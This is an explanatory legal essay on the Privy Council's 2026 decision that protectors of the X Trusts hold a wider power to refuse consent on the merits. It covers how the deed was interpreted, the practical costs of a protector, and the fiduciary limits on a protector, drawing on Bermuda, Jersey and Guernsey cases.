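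| Court of Appeal, Bermuda | X Trusts, February 2023 | Narrow | Reversed by the Board. |
| Privy Council | *A and 6 others v C and 13 others*, 19 March 2026 | Wider | Final decision on the protectors' role in the X Trusts. |

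## What the wording of the deed shows

Three courts interpreted the same schedule to the X Trusts deeds, and two of them concluded that it gave the protector the narrow role. The courts agreed on the rules of interpretation. A court asks what a reasonable person who knew the relevant background would have understood the words to mean, and disregards what the settlor privately intended. It checks each possible meaning against the rest of the document and considers the practical consequences of that meaning.

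In *Barnardo's v Buckinghamshire* (2018), the UK Supreme Court explained why judges should stay especially close to the text of pension scheme documents. Specialist lawyers draft these documents to last for decades, without the haste and compromise of a commercial negotiation. The documents also give rights to people who took no part in making them and may be unable to find out what the makers intended.

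The papers from Operation Protector made little difference. In December 1995 someone wrote on behalf of the protectors that their company had to be able to act "with full discretion". In January 2018 the protectors' own barrister advised them that their role was to review the trustees' decisions much as a court might. In the Supreme Court of Bermuda, Kawaley held that the protectors' own view of their powers was inadmissible, which would exclude both statements. He admitted some evidence of the scheme's purpose but found that it favoured neither side. On appeal, Gloster excluded the background papers altogether.

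### The word "consent"

The B branch's barrister, Simon Taube, began with the dictionary, telling Kawaley that "consent" ordinarily means agreement or permission. Someone whose agreement is necessary can choose whether to give it, so a clause requiring the protector's consent gives him a choice. A protector with the narrow role has no choice, because the result of his check determines what he must do. Taube called this an adjudication, like the court's task on a blessing application, and thought "consent" was the wrong word for it.

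Birt quoted this argument in his postscript to *Piedmont* and found it more convincing than Kawaley's reasons for rejecting it. He saw no reason to "cut down the ordinary and natural meaning" of the clause.

Kawaley found the argument against the narrow role compelling as a literal reading of the deed, and at first the case for that role seemed to him "too clever by half". He came to accept that case because he regarded the literal meaning as only a starting point and thought the rest of the deed supported the narrow role.

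Kawaley gave most weight to the fact that the deeds give the relevant powers to the trustees alone. The drafter distinguished between powers that belong to the trustees, powers that belong to the protectors, and powers that belong to the trustees but need the protectors' consent. The power to pay out capital is in the last group, so Kawaley thought that the decision was the trustees' and that the protectors played only an ancillary part in it. Green, for the A branch, called that part a "sign off" and pointed out that the settlor had not given the trustees and protectors a joint power to decide.

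Birt accepted that the power was not a joint one but still disagreed with the conclusion, because the trustee's right to decide whether to pay does not determine the grounds on which the protector may refuse consent. This seems right. In the earlier example of Maya's restaurant, the protector cannot pay her £300,000 himself because the power belongs to the trustee, but that does not explain why he should have to let the trustee pay her £1.5 million.

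Taube's argument also has limits, because "consent" can be compatible with a duty to agree in some circumstances. Leases, for example, often provide that the landlord must not unreasonably withhold consent. But that duty comes from the added words about unreasonable refusal, and the X Trusts deeds have no such words.

Kawaley thought the B branch's reading was the one that needed additional words, because he expected a drafter who wanted protectors to be more than watchdogs to say so. He contrasted the X Trusts with a Cayman Islands deed that made every power of the protector "absolute and uncontrolled". He thought the lack of similar wording in the X Trusts gave some support to the narrow role, but not enough to decide the case.

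Gloster also expected clear language, and Clarke added that the word "protector" more naturally described the narrow role. Briggs and Richards thought the word could describe either role.

### What follows from the absence of a test

The two sides had asked the Board to choose between the narrow and wider roles, as if the settlor must have had one or the other in mind. Briggs and Richards thought this approach was wrong. They asked instead what constraints, if any, the deed placed on the protectors, reading it in context and adding any constraints from the general law.

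This changed what a judge could infer from the deed's lack of a test. A judge who must choose between two roles has to look for other reasons, such as what protectors usually do or which role is less likely to cause deadlock. If the judge is instead listing constraints, the missing test can be taken to mean that the settlor did not impose one. Protectors have roughly the wider role if nobody has restricted their power to refuse.

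Briggs and Richards supported this with an example from property law. Under many leases, the tenant needs the landlord's consent to assign the lease, sublet, carry out improvements or keep a pet. The landlord can refuse without reasonable grounds unless a statute or the lease requires them, and the courts do not generally imply such a requirement. Generally, a person whose consent is needed has, in substance, a veto, limited perhaps only by a duty of good faith.

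This comparison is limited because a landlord may refuse consent to protect his own interests, but a fiduciary protector may not. Briggs and Richards used the comparison only to show what a bare requirement of consent means. They considered the protectors' fiduciary duties separately and found them compatible with the wider role.

Even a landlord who must not refuse consent unreasonably may turn down a tenant's reasonable proposal if he has a reasonable ground for refusing. But a protector with the narrow role decides only whether the trustee's proposal is reasonable, and must consent if it is.

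The Board's question may seem to favour the B branch, because the narrow role constrains the protectors and the wider role largely does not. If the Board had asked what powers the deed gave the protectors, the missing words might seem to help the A branch instead. Green had argued in Bermuda that nothing in the deeds gave the protectors a discretion parallel to the trustees'.

The clause forbids the trustees to pay out capital without the protectors' consent. The protectors would have only a narrow role if they had to consent to every lawful and rational proposal, but no words in the schedule impose that duty.

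A court may read a clause more narrowly than its natural meaning only if something in the document supports that reading. Briggs and Richards took this rule mainly from *Arnold v Britton*, a 2015 decision of the UK Supreme Court, and concluded that the X Trusts deeds offered "no peg on which to hang the Narrow Role". Practical consequences such as cost and deadlock can help a judge choose between meanings the words can have, but they do not allow a judge to add a restriction with no basis in the words.

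The Board also treated the gap as deliberate. It relied on a presumption, which it traced to a judgment of 1844, that people who write down some of their terms have written down all of them. Briggs and Richards thought most apparent gaps are deliberate, perhaps especially in carefully prepared documents. A settlor may decide, after taking advice, to rely on a fiduciary's good sense rather than bind him with rules.

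This is doubtful as an account of what happened in the 1990s. Giles Clarke, the B branch's expert, gave evidence that there was no clear view at the time of how much discretion such clauses gave a protector. Some drafters may never have considered the question. And in most of the X Trusts, the trustees themselves had added the clauses that restricted their powers.

But the Board held only that the gap "must be taken to have been" deliberate. This is a presumption about how to read the document and does not depend on evidence that anyone discussed the point. It also did not matter to the Board that trustees had added the clauses. The trustees had used powers that the settlors had delegated to them, and nobody suggested that a clause's meaning should depend on who had added it.

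### Could the court imply a limit?

Courts sometimes imply a term, meaning they treat a document as including something its makers did not write down. Kawaley said he had found the narrow role by interpretation alone, and that implying a term would be "a dramatic thing to do". On appeal, the B branch argued that he had implied one, because the words in the deed could not have the meaning he gave them. The Court of Appeal agreed with his interpretation but indicated it would also have been willing to imply a term. Briggs and Richards considered two kinds of implied term and rejected both.

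The Court of Appeal had in mind a term implied in law, which is one that the law attaches to a type of relationship. But the title "protector" has no fixed legal meaning, so a settlor who gives someone that title and a veto has not indicated how the person should use the veto. These protectors are fiduciaries and paid professionals, but that does not indicate it either, because the trustees are too, and they have very wide discretion.

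A term implied in fact depends on the particular document. It must be necessary to make the document work in practice, or so obvious that its makers did not need to mention it. Lawyers test obviousness by asking whether the makers would have replied "Of course" if an officious bystander had suggested the term during drafting. The term must also be clear.

A term imposing the narrow role would fail all these requirements. The X Trusts can work without it, even if the wider role makes deadlock more likely. The term is hardly obvious, since judges in the same case disagreed about it. And if the deeds did need another term, it is not clear which one the settlors would have chosen. They might have wanted the full narrow role, a ban on unreasonable refusals, or a list of matters for the protectors to consider.

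The disagreement among the judges would be an equally good reason not to imply a term giving the protectors the wider role. The Board did not need to imply such a term, because it had already found that the clauses allowed the protectors to judge the merits.

### Clues elsewhere in the deed

Kawaley and Gloster found support for the narrow role in several other provisions of the deeds. Briggs and Richards found no support for it anywhere, and thought two of the same provisions supported the wider role.

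The first is paragraph 8 of the schedule, which allows the protectors to give up any of their powers, revocably or permanently. They may also waive the need for their consent, for a particular matter or more generally, even after the trustees have made their decision.

Kawaley thought this showed that the protectors had only a secondary role, because they could dispense with the need for their consent. He also relied on the textbook *The International Trust*, which states that the holder of a "fiduciary power in the full sense" cannot release it. Since the protectors could release their powers, he inferred that they held something less than a full fiduciary power, which he thought fitted the narrow role.

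Briggs and Richards drew the opposite conclusion. If the settlor had wanted the protectors to check that the trustees were acting lawfully, it is hard to see why he would have let them stop checking whenever they liked. Green suggested that a waiver might be useful if a decision was urgent, or if the trustees wanted to repeat something the protectors had already approved. These examples did not persuade the Board, and they do not explain why the protectors could give up the role permanently.

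The Board's reading is slightly stronger. A protector who trusts the trustees' judgment might sensibly tell them that they need his consent only for large payments. There is less reason to let him excuse them from a check on whether their payments are lawful. But paragraph 8 is not absurd under the narrow role, because an unlawful payment would remain unlawful despite the waiver, and a beneficiary could still challenge it in court. Paragraph 8 is also slightly at odds with the wider role, because a family that wants protectors to provide long-term stability might not want them to be able to abandon their powers.

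Paragraph 12 is ambiguous in the same way. It removes the need for consent whenever a trust has no protector, so the trustees can then act without either kind of check.

Paragraph 13 is better evidence. It requires joint protectors to decide unanimously. If they cannot agree on whether to give consent, the trustees may go ahead without it, but must first consult each protector and take account of his views.

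The need for the protectors' consent disappears if they disagree with each other, and Kawaley thought this an even clearer sign that their role was secondary. Taube argued that the trustees' duty to take account of each protector's views showed that protectors could consider the merits of a proposal. Kawaley agreed that they could, but thought this was true whether their role was narrow or wide. A protector with the narrow role may tell the trustees that he dislikes a lawful proposal, but he cannot block it for that reason.

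The Board's objection is clearest when one of two protectors thinks a proposed payment is unlawful and the other is happy with it. If the protectors have the narrow role, they are there to prevent unlawful payments, yet the trustees may consult the one who objects and then make the payment anyway. Briggs and Richards would have expected the deed at least to require the trustees to take legal advice first. If the protectors have the wider role, they may only disagree about whether the payment is wise, and it makes sense to leave the final decision to the trustees.

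This is the most persuasive of the clues, and Kawaley does not answer it. He was right that paragraph 13 gives the trustees priority, since a single protector cannot block a payment if another is willing to consent. But it does not follow that the protectors may consider only whether the payment is lawful. The paragraph may never have applied in practice, because the same two companies have served as protectors across the trusts, but the court must still interpret it as part of the deed.

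The Board also relied on the small number of matters that need consent, namely appointments of capital and dealings or votes involving the Specified Securities. Briggs and Richards thought that a settlor who wanted the narrow role would probably have required consent for more of the trustees' acts, or for all of them, because he would be concerned about any breach of trust.

This is less convincing because checking takes time and money, and a settlor might reasonably limit it to decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. Trustees make a similar choice when they ask a court to bless only their most important decisions.

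The fact that the list includes votes is better evidence of the protectors' role than the list's length. The B branch argued that protectors with the narrow role could not make the trustees follow a common policy on their OpCo shares. Green replied that such protectors could still make sure each trustee knew about the family's views and the other trustees' policies. Kawaley thought either role could produce coherence if the protectors applied it consistently.

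If one trust's trustees want to vote for a merger and another's want to vote against it, and reasonable trustees could do either, protectors with the narrow role would have to consent to both votes. That would defeat the purpose of coordinating the votes. The paragraph on capital also requires "prior written consent", and it would be odd if those words had a different meaning there.

The A branch also relied on the word "discretion", which the drafter used for many of the trustees' powers and for the protectors' decision about whether there is an emergency, but not in the consent clauses. Briggs and Richards replied that the drafter had used the word inconsistently. The trustees' power to exclude people from the class of beneficiaries and the protectors' powers to designate securities and waive consent all obviously involve a choice, but the deed does not describe any of them as discretionary.

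Another, simpler explanation is that the consent clauses only restrict the trustees and do not expressly grant the protectors a power, so the drafter had no obvious place to put the word.

The weakest clue is the protectors' lack of an indemnity, a promise to cover liabilities out of the trust fund. The trustees have one, but most of the deeds let the protectors recover only their expenses. Kawaley thought that professionals would not usually take on important decisions without an indemnity, and that these protectors therefore probably had a more limited role. But he acknowledged that they also had no indemnity for powers that were wholly their own, such as replacing the trustees. Gloster thought the point was at best "perhaps slightly supportive" of the narrow role. Green did not rely on it before the Board, which found it unhelpful.

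### What different wording could change

A settlor who wants the protector to have the narrow role can include a duty to consent, which the X Trusts deeds lack. The deed could require the protector to agree to any proposal that reasonable, properly informed trustees could make. A provision that the protector must not unreasonably withhold consent would probably not be enough, because a protector can have reasonable grounds for opposing a reasonable proposal. Such a provision would be closer to Birt's requirement that a protector's decision be one that a reasonable protector could make.

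The Cayman wording, with its "absolute and uncontrolled" power, would make the wider role explicit. Since the Board's decision, a protector under a deed like those of the X Trusts can judge the merits without such wording, though it might affect other questions, such as his liability for refusing consent.

A settlor can also choose something in between. Gloster noted that a deed could specify what a protector must consider and what he must ignore. The deed might, for example, let him refuse a payment because the beneficiary is too young to manage the money, but not because he thinks other relatives deserve it more.

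The effect of less direct wording would be harder to predict. Briggs and Richards mentioned several provisions they might have expected if the settlor had intended the narrow role, such as a rule that only people qualified to assess legality could be protectors, or a requirement for legal advice when joint protectors disagreed. A court would have more reason to find the narrow role in a deed with several of these features and no power to waive consent. The Board did not decide whether that would be enough without an express duty to consent.

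The effect of an ordinary consent clause could also depend on the law that governs the trust. Green told the Court of Appeal that legislation could give one a different effect, but that England, Bermuda and Jersey had no such legislation.

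## What a protector adds, and what a second judgment costs

The Board could decide the X Trusts appeal mainly from the wording of the deeds, but much of the argument in each court was more practical. A protector costs money and slows the trustee down, so a settlor who appoints one presumably expects some benefit, and the two branches of the family disagreed about what that benefit was.

### Does the court already do this job?

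Birt thought that a protector who could only check whether a proposal was rational would be "almost redundant". A trustee can already ask a court to bless an important decision, and the protector would only repeat the court's test. Birt also argued that settlors who wanted someone to assess rationality would look for a lawyer, but they usually appoint themselves or a friend or adviser whose judgment they trust.

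Briggs and Richards agreed, adding that a settlor no doubt expects the trustees to be responsible people who do their duty and take advice when they need it. The judges could not see why he would then appoint someone else just to check that the trustees were acting lawfully.

A settlor could sensibly want a protector to look for omissions, because responsible trustees make mistakes. The trustees in *Piedmont* were professionals, yet they first went to court without UK tax advice. The protector, another professional company, had already consented and evidently had not noticed the omission.

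In the Supreme Court of Bermuda, Kawaley denied that the narrow role was minor. He expected that a protector's answer would often make a court application unnecessary, and that in other cases the protector's consent would make the application cheaper. For the beneficiaries, an out-of-court check would take less time and money than a hearing. He suggested that the efficiency of this arrangement might explain why so few disputes about consent had reached the courts. But such disputes would be just as rare if protectors had the wider role and usually reached agreement with the trustees.

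*Rawcliffe v Steele*, an older Isle of Man appeal, supports this view. Hegarty, one of the judges, thought a court might find it difficult in practice to ensure that trustees had made proper enquiries before choosing whom to benefit, but that a protector who could refuse consent "could much more readily ensure that they had done so".

Birt's redundancy argument is convincing for the largest decisions and rather weak for routine ones. When a lot of money is at stake, trustees want a court's blessing because it protects them from later claims, which a protector's consent does not do. Grant doubted that having a protector did much to remove the need for a blessing in such cases, and noted that an English appeal judge had described the blessing procedure as intended to be "quick and accessible". But few trustees would ask a court to approve a year's school fees. If the deed requires consent for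 that payment, the protector may be the only person outside the trust company who looks at it before the money is paid.

Kawaley's other answer was that protectors link the beneficiaries to distant trustees. He thought they could "stress-test" a proposal by suggesting alternatives, and Gloster thought they could point out things about the family that the trustees ought to consider. A protector can do this useful work without a veto. A settlor who wanted only a link could require the trustees to consult the protector and take account of his views. The X Trusts deeds require this when joint protectors disagree.

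*Piedmont* gives some idea of what a protector can add by considering the merits. The protector would not accept the November 2019 proposal, and the trustees later changed the shares. At the fund's value shortly before the hearing, the change cut each adult grandchild's share by about $870,000 and raised the share of each of the three siblings in the older generation by about $2.2 million. Under the narrow role, the protector could have refused the earlier proposal only if it was irrational. The father died in April 2020 and the trustees then invited fresh submissions from everyone, so the protector was not the only reason for the change. Some of those involved, especially the grandchildren, did not think the change was an improvement.

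### Watchdog or final decision-maker?

Gloster's main objection to the wider role was that it put the protector above the trustees. In her example, the trustees want to pay capital to one beneficiary, M. The protectors think another beneficiary, N, should also receive something, the trustees disagree, and the protectors refuse consent. Everyone has acted rationally, but nobody is paid, and in her view the protectors have effectively made that decision. She thought protectors should supervise the trustees and "sign off" their decisions, and could not be "the ultimate decision makers".

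Her colleague Clarke thought the narrow role gave trustees and protectors a "simple, clear, efficient and complementary" division of work, in which the trustees would decide what was best for the family and the protectors would check that the trustees had decided properly.

The Board replied that both kinds of protector protect people, but from different harms. Gloster herself noted that the wider role includes the narrow one, so a family whose protector has the wider role still has its watchdog.

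She was right that a refusal is final unless someone changes his mind or a court intervenes. But the protectors in her example can only stop the payment to M. They cannot pay N or make the trustees do so. Her more serious worry was about the threat of a veto, because protectors who make clear that they will agree to nothing for M unless N is paid too are close to running the trust. Birt answered that a protector who does this is misusing his power. That is a good answer in law, but in practice it may be hard to tell whether a protector is explaining his concerns or dictating terms.

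Gloster gave another example, in which a young woman wants to go to university and the trustees decide to pay. They know that the settlor was vehement that university would be a waste of time for her, and that she has behaved irresponsibly in the past, but they have enough confidence in her present plans. Gloster found it very surprising that protectors could refuse consent in these circumstances.

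The Board did not discuss this example, but part of its reasoning helps. Protectors must be loyal to the beneficiaries and not to the settlor, so they could not refuse just because he disapproved of university. They would have to rely on her past behaviour. The case then looks much like Birt's example of a large payment to a young grandchild, which he used to show why settlors want protectors with a real choice. The trustee may be too generous, as Birt's example suggests, or the protector too strict, as Gloster's does, but neither example shows which risk concerned a particular settlor more.

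Gloster also relied on *Davidson v Seelig*, a 2016 English case in which the judge described similar protectors as having limited powers. But the judge also provisionally accepted that they had no "general power or duty to supervise the administration of the settlements". That counts against the watchdog argument, because someone who may look only at a few kinds of decision is a strange choice for a general guard against misconduct, though he could still guard against it in those decisions.

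Green, for the A branch, tried to give the watchdog argument a firmer legal basis before the Board. He argued that protectors owe their duties to the beneficiaries, whose only right against the trustees is to have them act lawfully. He concluded that a protector who blocks a lawful payment protects none of the beneficiaries' rights.

Briggs and Richards thought this a "blinkered" view of those rights. If the settlor sets up a trust where trustees and protectors work together, the beneficiaries are entitled to everything that arrangement gives them, including the protectors' judgment. They also noticed that Green's argument conflicted with his acceptance that a settlor could expressly choose the wider role. If protectors could only ever enforce lawful conduct, it is hard to see how that choice could be valid.

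### Duplication, delay and expense

The A branch's remaining argument was that the wider role is wasteful, because after trustees have considered a payment in detail, protectors consider it again at the trust's expense. Gloster thought this was wasteful duplication at best and a cause of deadlock at worst. Clarke expected the wider role to lead in some cases to "duplication, delay, cost and conflict" that the narrow role would avoid.

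Taube, for the B branch, answered that protectors would have to consider a proposal carefully in either role. He added that whoever put the consent clauses into the deeds must have known this would take time and money, and thought it worthwhile. The same is true of anyone who requires a second opinion, so the expense is no reason to think that the settlor wanted a cheaper and more limited one.

The Board had no evidence of how trusts with wider-role protectors work in practice. Briggs and Richards expected little delay if trustees kept protectors informed and asked for their views while developing a proposal. They regarded any significant extra cost as "a matter of speculation" and thought any extra cost would be small for these trusts.

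The lack of evidence counted against the A branch because it was making the claim, but it does not show that the wider role is cheap or quick. *Piedmont* suggests that the delay can be considerable. About fourteen months passed between the proposal the protector would not accept and the one it accepted. The father's death accounts for some of that time, and the trustees' refusal to give the protector their detailed reasons may also account for some.

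Delay can also cost much more than fees. While the settlor of the Piedmont Trust was alive and had mental capacity, the beneficiaries could receive their money free of US tax. If the settlor had died during those fourteen months, they would have faced substantial US tax bills. The settlor was still alive when the case came to court, but this risk was one of the main reasons for ending the trust.

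### What if the trust is small?

Briggs and Richards said the extra cost would be small, but they were talking about trusts worth billions of pounds. Suppose that judging the merits adds £15,000 in professional fees to each decision (an invented figure). That is less than 0.001 per cent of a £2 billion fund, 0.3 per cent of a £5 million fund and 3 per cent of a £500,000 fund. One such decision a year could use up much of the smallest fund's investment return. If its trustee wanted to pay £20,000 for a beneficiary's training course, the second opinion would cost three-quarters as much as the course, so the Board's answer about cost does not hold for a trust of this size.

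Taube's answer is more convincing. A protector with the narrow role has to find out whether the trustees were properly informed, so he must read much the same accounts, tax advice and reasons as one with the wider role. Once he has read them, he may not need much longer to decide whether the payment is a good idea.

If the protector is an unpaid friend of the family, the wider role could even cost less than the narrower one. In the example of Maya's restaurant, the friend has known her all her life and can judge whether she is ready for £1.5 million without paying anyone, but he would probably need a lawyer to tell him whether a reasonable trustee could make the payment. A professional protector is more likely to increase the cost by judging the merits, because it probably owes a duty of care and will want to record why it agreed or refused.

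Some of the expense comes from requiring consent at all. In a Jersey case from 2020, *In the matter of the B Trust*, a trustee wanted to pay one beneficiary £50,000. The protectors needed certain confidential information to decide, but there were concerns about showing it to them, and the Royal Court dispensed with their consent for that payment. Protectors need information in either role, so the narrow role would not obviously have avoided the problem.

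Kawaley's out-of-court check is also most valuable in a small trust, because the trustee can rarely afford a blessing application. But a disagreement is more serious there too, since the trust may be unable to pay for a court to resolve it.

This gives the settlor of a small trust a reason to consider whether to require consent for every payment. But it gives a court little reason to read an ordinary consent clause differently, because "consent" means the same thing however small the fund is.

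### The debate among practitioners

Lawyers began to take sides soon after the Bermuda and Jersey judgments of 2021. Kawaley had written that Green's arguments for the narrow role grew on him "like a Siren song". Cooper (2021) replied in *Protectors' Powers* that the Sirens were unreliable guides who lured their listeners onto the rocks. Christie used the same image in the title of his 2022 article.

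Cooper mostly relied on Birt's reasons. He added that settlors rarely if ever choose a protector for legal expertise, but choose someone who understands them and the family. This is a barrister's observation rather than a survey finding, and the two companies that act as protectors of the X Trusts are an obvious exception. He also thought that the two judgments could not both be right and that a higher court would have to review the question.

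Four of the six articles that Briggs and Richards listed appeared in one journal, *Trusts & Trustees*, in 2022. Egan, Hayton and Hubbard argued for the wider role, and Renouf and Flavin argued for the narrow one. The judgment records which side each took but does not discuss their reasons. Egan's title asked whether protectors were "mere toothless tigers", which is roughly Birt's complaint about the narrow role.

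Some of these writers had already argued the point in court. Christie and Renouf were on opposite sides in *Piedmont*, where Renouf could not cite any authority for the narrow role. Hubbard appears to be the barrister who acted for the protector in *PTNZ*. Their experience may have made them better informed, but it also means that the articles, which divide five to one, are not all independent opinions.

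Hayton's support for the wider role is more interesting because Kawaley had drawn on *The International Trust*, a textbook that Grant attributes to Hayton and that describes a protector as having a "watchdog" role. If Hayton wrote that and also favoured the wider role, the description cannot have been meant to settle the question. Briggs and Richards found that neither this book nor two other leading textbooks discussed the choice between the roles. The 2025 edition of *Snell's Equity* discussed it and preferred the wider role. Gloster, writing before that edition came out, had found the commentaries interesting but unhelpful because they simply repeated the opposing views.

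Grant drew a comparison with pensions law, where the most important powers in a scheme usually need the agreement of both the employer and the trustee. He wrote that nobody had ever argued that the party whose consent was required had only a limited power of review. The comparison supports the ordinary meaning of "consent". It is less useful for explaining a protector's purpose, because an employer has its own money at stake in a pension scheme, while a fiduciary protector must not act for his own benefit.

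Pensions lawyers do not seem to think they learned much from the Board's decision in return. Pensions Barrister's *An interesting (but not important) trust case* (2026) said the judgment was not urgent reading for them, because it concerned a specialised offshore arrangement and depended on the wording of the deed.

Trust lawyers have treated it as far more important. Mondaq's *Consent as control*, a commentary from the Cayman Islands, described the protector as "not merely a referee" and advised settlors who want only a watchdog to say so clearly. Gloster had expected the reverse, that a settlor who wanted the wider role would say so clearly.

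The law firm Macfarlanes had instructed Green for the A branch, the losing side. It called the decision significant for any trust whose protector has a power of consent in its article *The role of the protector*. The legal website Mondaq republished the article under Doherty's name, with a summary that warned that protectors might have to go through the same rigorous process as trustees and raised questions about cost and practicality.

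That probably overstates the work. A trustee has to consider who in the family should receive something, how much and when, whereas the protector only has to decide whether to consent to the trustee's proposal. But a cautious professional protector may well do more than the law requires, and the trust will pay for the extra work.

Tax could be a further cost. The expert evidence in Bermuda did not settle whether it is, and the Board did not discuss tax. *The Tax Consequences of Protectors with the "Wider Role"* (Trusts and Estates, 2026) has since addressed the subject.

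## How a protector must use its own judgment

The protectors of the X Trusts may refuse a lawful proposal because they think it is a bad one, but their fiduciary duties prevent them from refusing for any reason they like. Briggs and Richards called the limits these duties impose "formidable". The deeds contain no test for giving consent, so these duties are almost the only guide the protectors have.

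### Loyalty, purpose and care

Briggs and Richards took the bans on unauthorised profit and conflicts of interest to mean that protectors must use their powers only for the beneficiaries. Professional protectors can still charge fees if the deed allows it, as the X Trusts schedule does. But a protector who owns an investment firm could not agree to a payment on condition that the trustee moved part of the fund to that firm, even if the firm was a good one.

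He must also use his power for the purpose for which the settlor gave it, and he can break this duty even if he gains nothing himself. Briggs and Richards gave the example of protectors who use their veto to "cajole" trustees into accepting their views on other parts of the trust's administration, where the trustees have not asked for consent and may not need it. In the example of Maya's restaurant, the protector might be happy with the £1.5 million payment but think that the trustee keeps too much of the fund in bonds. He may tell the trustee so, but he may not hold up Maya's money until the trustee sells the bonds, even if he is right.

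A protector must also meet Birt's test by weighing the relevant considerations and reaching a reasonable decision. Paid professionals probably owe a duty of care as well, unless the deed excuses them. A protector can be careless in refusing or delaying as well as in consenting. In *Piedmont*, where large US tax bills were at stake, a professional might have found it hard to justify leaving a request unanswered for months. The Board did not discuss how much care an unpaid friend must take.

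### Do these duties imply the narrow role?

Green, for the A branch, tried to derive the narrow role from the protectors' fiduciary duties. He argued, among other things, that beneficiaries are entitled only to lawful conduct by the trustees. The Board thought this argument blinkered. Green added that the wider role might give beneficiaries a protector who carried out the settlor's wishes at all costs, despite owing the settlor no duty.

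Green's other argument was that protectors, unlike trustees, have no authority to favour one beneficiary over the rest. He reasoned that protectors owe their duties to the whole class, so they could not weigh the merits of giving money to one cousin and leaving out another. They could only check that the trustee had properly considered all the cousins.

Briggs and Richards thought this argument either assumed its own conclusion or ruled out too much. Green had accepted that a settlor could expressly give protectors the wider role, even in a discretionary trust. If every protector had a duty that prevented him from considering a payment to one beneficiary on its merits, no protector could perform that role, however clearly the settlor had asked for it. The judges thought that protectors with the wider role must have whatever authority they need to perform it. A fiduciary's duties depend on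 the job he has agreed to do, so a court has to decide what the job is before it can say exactly what loyalty requires.

A payment can be in the "best interests of the beneficiaries" even if it benefits only some of them. Almost every payment from a discretionary trust helps one person and leaves less for everyone else. If a protector could consent only when the whole class gained, he would have to refuse most payments. Birt said that a protector may often find he should consent because a payment benefits "one or more" of the beneficiaries. The protector must still consider the others, and he may refuse if he thinks the payment leaves them with too little.

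### The settlor's wishes

A protector who was the settlor's friend can find it difficult to be loyal to the beneficiaries. In the leading case, *Re A and B Trusts*, decided by the Royal Court of Jersey in 2012, several beneficiaries of two family trusts asked the court to remove the protector of both. In evidence that Briggs and Richards quote, the protector said he had a duty to ensure that the trustees broadly followed the settlors' wishes, though they should also use their discretion wisely as circumstances changed.

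The judge, Howard Page, found that the protector mistakenly saw himself as the "living guardian and enforcer" of the settlor's wishes. Even a settlor cannot insist that trustees follow his wishes. They need only give those wishes due regard, and a protector's duty is at most to do his best to see that the trustees do so. From the moment a protector accepts the office, his paramount duty is to the beneficiaries.

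Page removed the protector, although he accepted that the protector had acted in good faith throughout. According to Ogier's *Removal of Protectors* (2013), the protector's view of his role had led him to take too active a part in managing the trusts, and his relations with most of the adult beneficiaries had broken down irretrievably. Law Journals' *Re the A Trust [2012] JRC169A* adds that he attacked the beneficiaries vigorously during the case while insisting that he felt no hostility towards them. The court asks whether keeping a protector in office would harm the running of the trust, much as it would for a trustee; friction alone does not justify removal. Guernsey's court later took the same approach, as Law Journals' *Re The K Trust Guernsey Judgment 31/2015* reports.

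Ogier, which had acted for the trustee, pointed out that the protector saw looking after the settlors' wishes as only part of his job and had also accepted a duty to the beneficiaries. His stated view was therefore milder than the court's label, and his removal had a good deal to do with his behaviour and the state of the family. The case is clear authority that a protector may not enforce a settlor's wishes, but a court would not necessarily remove every protector who gave them too much weight.

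The A branch also relied on the case to support the narrow role. It argued that if a protector need only see that the trustees have considered the settlor's wishes, perhaps he has done his job once he knows that they decided properly. The Court of Appeal in Bermuda accepted this argument. Briggs and Richards rejected it because Page was describing only what a protector should do about the settlor's wishes, not everything that a protector may do for the beneficiaries.

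*Piedmont* is harder to reconcile with Page's rule. Birt quoted the rule with approval. He also quoted a judge in *Rawcliffe v Steele* who said that a protector may express the settlor's wishes to the trustees but do no more than that. Yet in his postscript, Birt gave those wishes as a reason for having a protector. In his example of the generous payment to a young grandchild, he thought the settlor would intend the protector to be able to refuse consent, so that the trustees ran the trust as the settlor wished. He also listed knowledge of the settlor's wishes among the things a protector most needs. Taken literally, this is close to the role that Page said a protector does not have.

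The passages fit together better if Birt was explaining why settlors appoint protectors and Page was explaining what protectors must do once they accept. A settlor may choose a friend who shares his views about young people and money, hoping those views will influence the friend's decisions. The friend may take them into account, but he must still decide for himself whether a payment would be good for the beneficiaries.

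Suppose Maya's grandmother, who made the trust, wrote in a letter that nobody should receive more than £500,000 before the age of thirty. The protector may treat the letter as the considered opinion of someone who knew the family well. If he is already worried about Maya's inexperience, it may strengthen his doubts. But if he thinks the business is sound and Maya is unusually capable, he cannot refuse simply because the letter contains a limit. The line between these cases is not sharp, because a settlor's wishes are always relevant and can properly decide a close case.

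The protector should also ask why the settlor held those wishes. Birt cited a Jersey case from 2021 about a man who was in litigation with a family member and wanted to exclude a relative from the trusts. Trustees may give such wishes little weight if they rest on unreasonable hostility. A protector who must judge for himself should presumably be able to do the same.

Briggs and Richards leave a little of the same ambiguity. They suggest a wider-role protector may be there to protect "the beneficiaries and the settlor" from payments that stray too far from the family's expectations, but they also say the protector must not serve the settlor's interests. The settlor may be pleased with what the protector does but has no right to demand it.

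### A protector who took the trustee's decision again

A later Jersey case shows how a protector can confuse his own job with the settlor's wishes and with the trustee's job. Binnington (2024), in *In the Matter of the Representation of Summit Services Limited*, considered four family trusts with net assets of about £75 million, including a portfolio of London property. The trustee was dividing the assets among the branches of the family, and decided to divide one branch's assets equally between trusts for the two brothers and a sister in that branch.

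In 2015 their father, a son of the settlor, wrote that the daughter's side should instead have a fixed £1.8 million, which the trustee put at about 9 per cent of the branch's assets. His reasons included that she had her own family and a successful career, and that she had never worked in the family business. The brothers agreed with him, but their sister did not.

The deeds required the consent of the protector, a company run by two sons of the previous protector, and it refused. The previous protector had been the settlor's friend and banking adviser. In 2018 he had written that his room for discretion was "non-existent" where the head of a branch had expressed his wishes. One of his sons considered the matter again in April 2024. He gave some weight to the settlor's and the father's wishes, the family's cultural traditions and the brothers' work in the business. He also considered that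 the sister had received less from the family's assets than her brothers, and that deadlock was undesirable. He found "marginally more factors" in favour of an unequal split and decided that the sister should receive less.

Binnington noted that most of the factors the protector gave weight to were versions of what the settlor and the father had wanted. His more important criticism was that the protector seemed to have asked how it would divide the assets itself, when that was for the trustee to decide and the protector should have been reviewing the trustee's decision. In such a review, it mattered that the protector only marginally preferred an unequal split.

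A protector who is choosing between two divisions can choose the one he slightly prefers, but a slight preference is a weak reason to block a division that a careful trustee has already chosen.

These comments did not bind the protector. Nobody had asked for an order about its refusal, and Binnington offered them in case the protector wanted to reconsider. He also left open whether protectors have the narrow role or the wider one, because nobody had argued the question before him. His criticism still makes sense now that the Board has chosen the wider role, because it does not depend on the narrow one.

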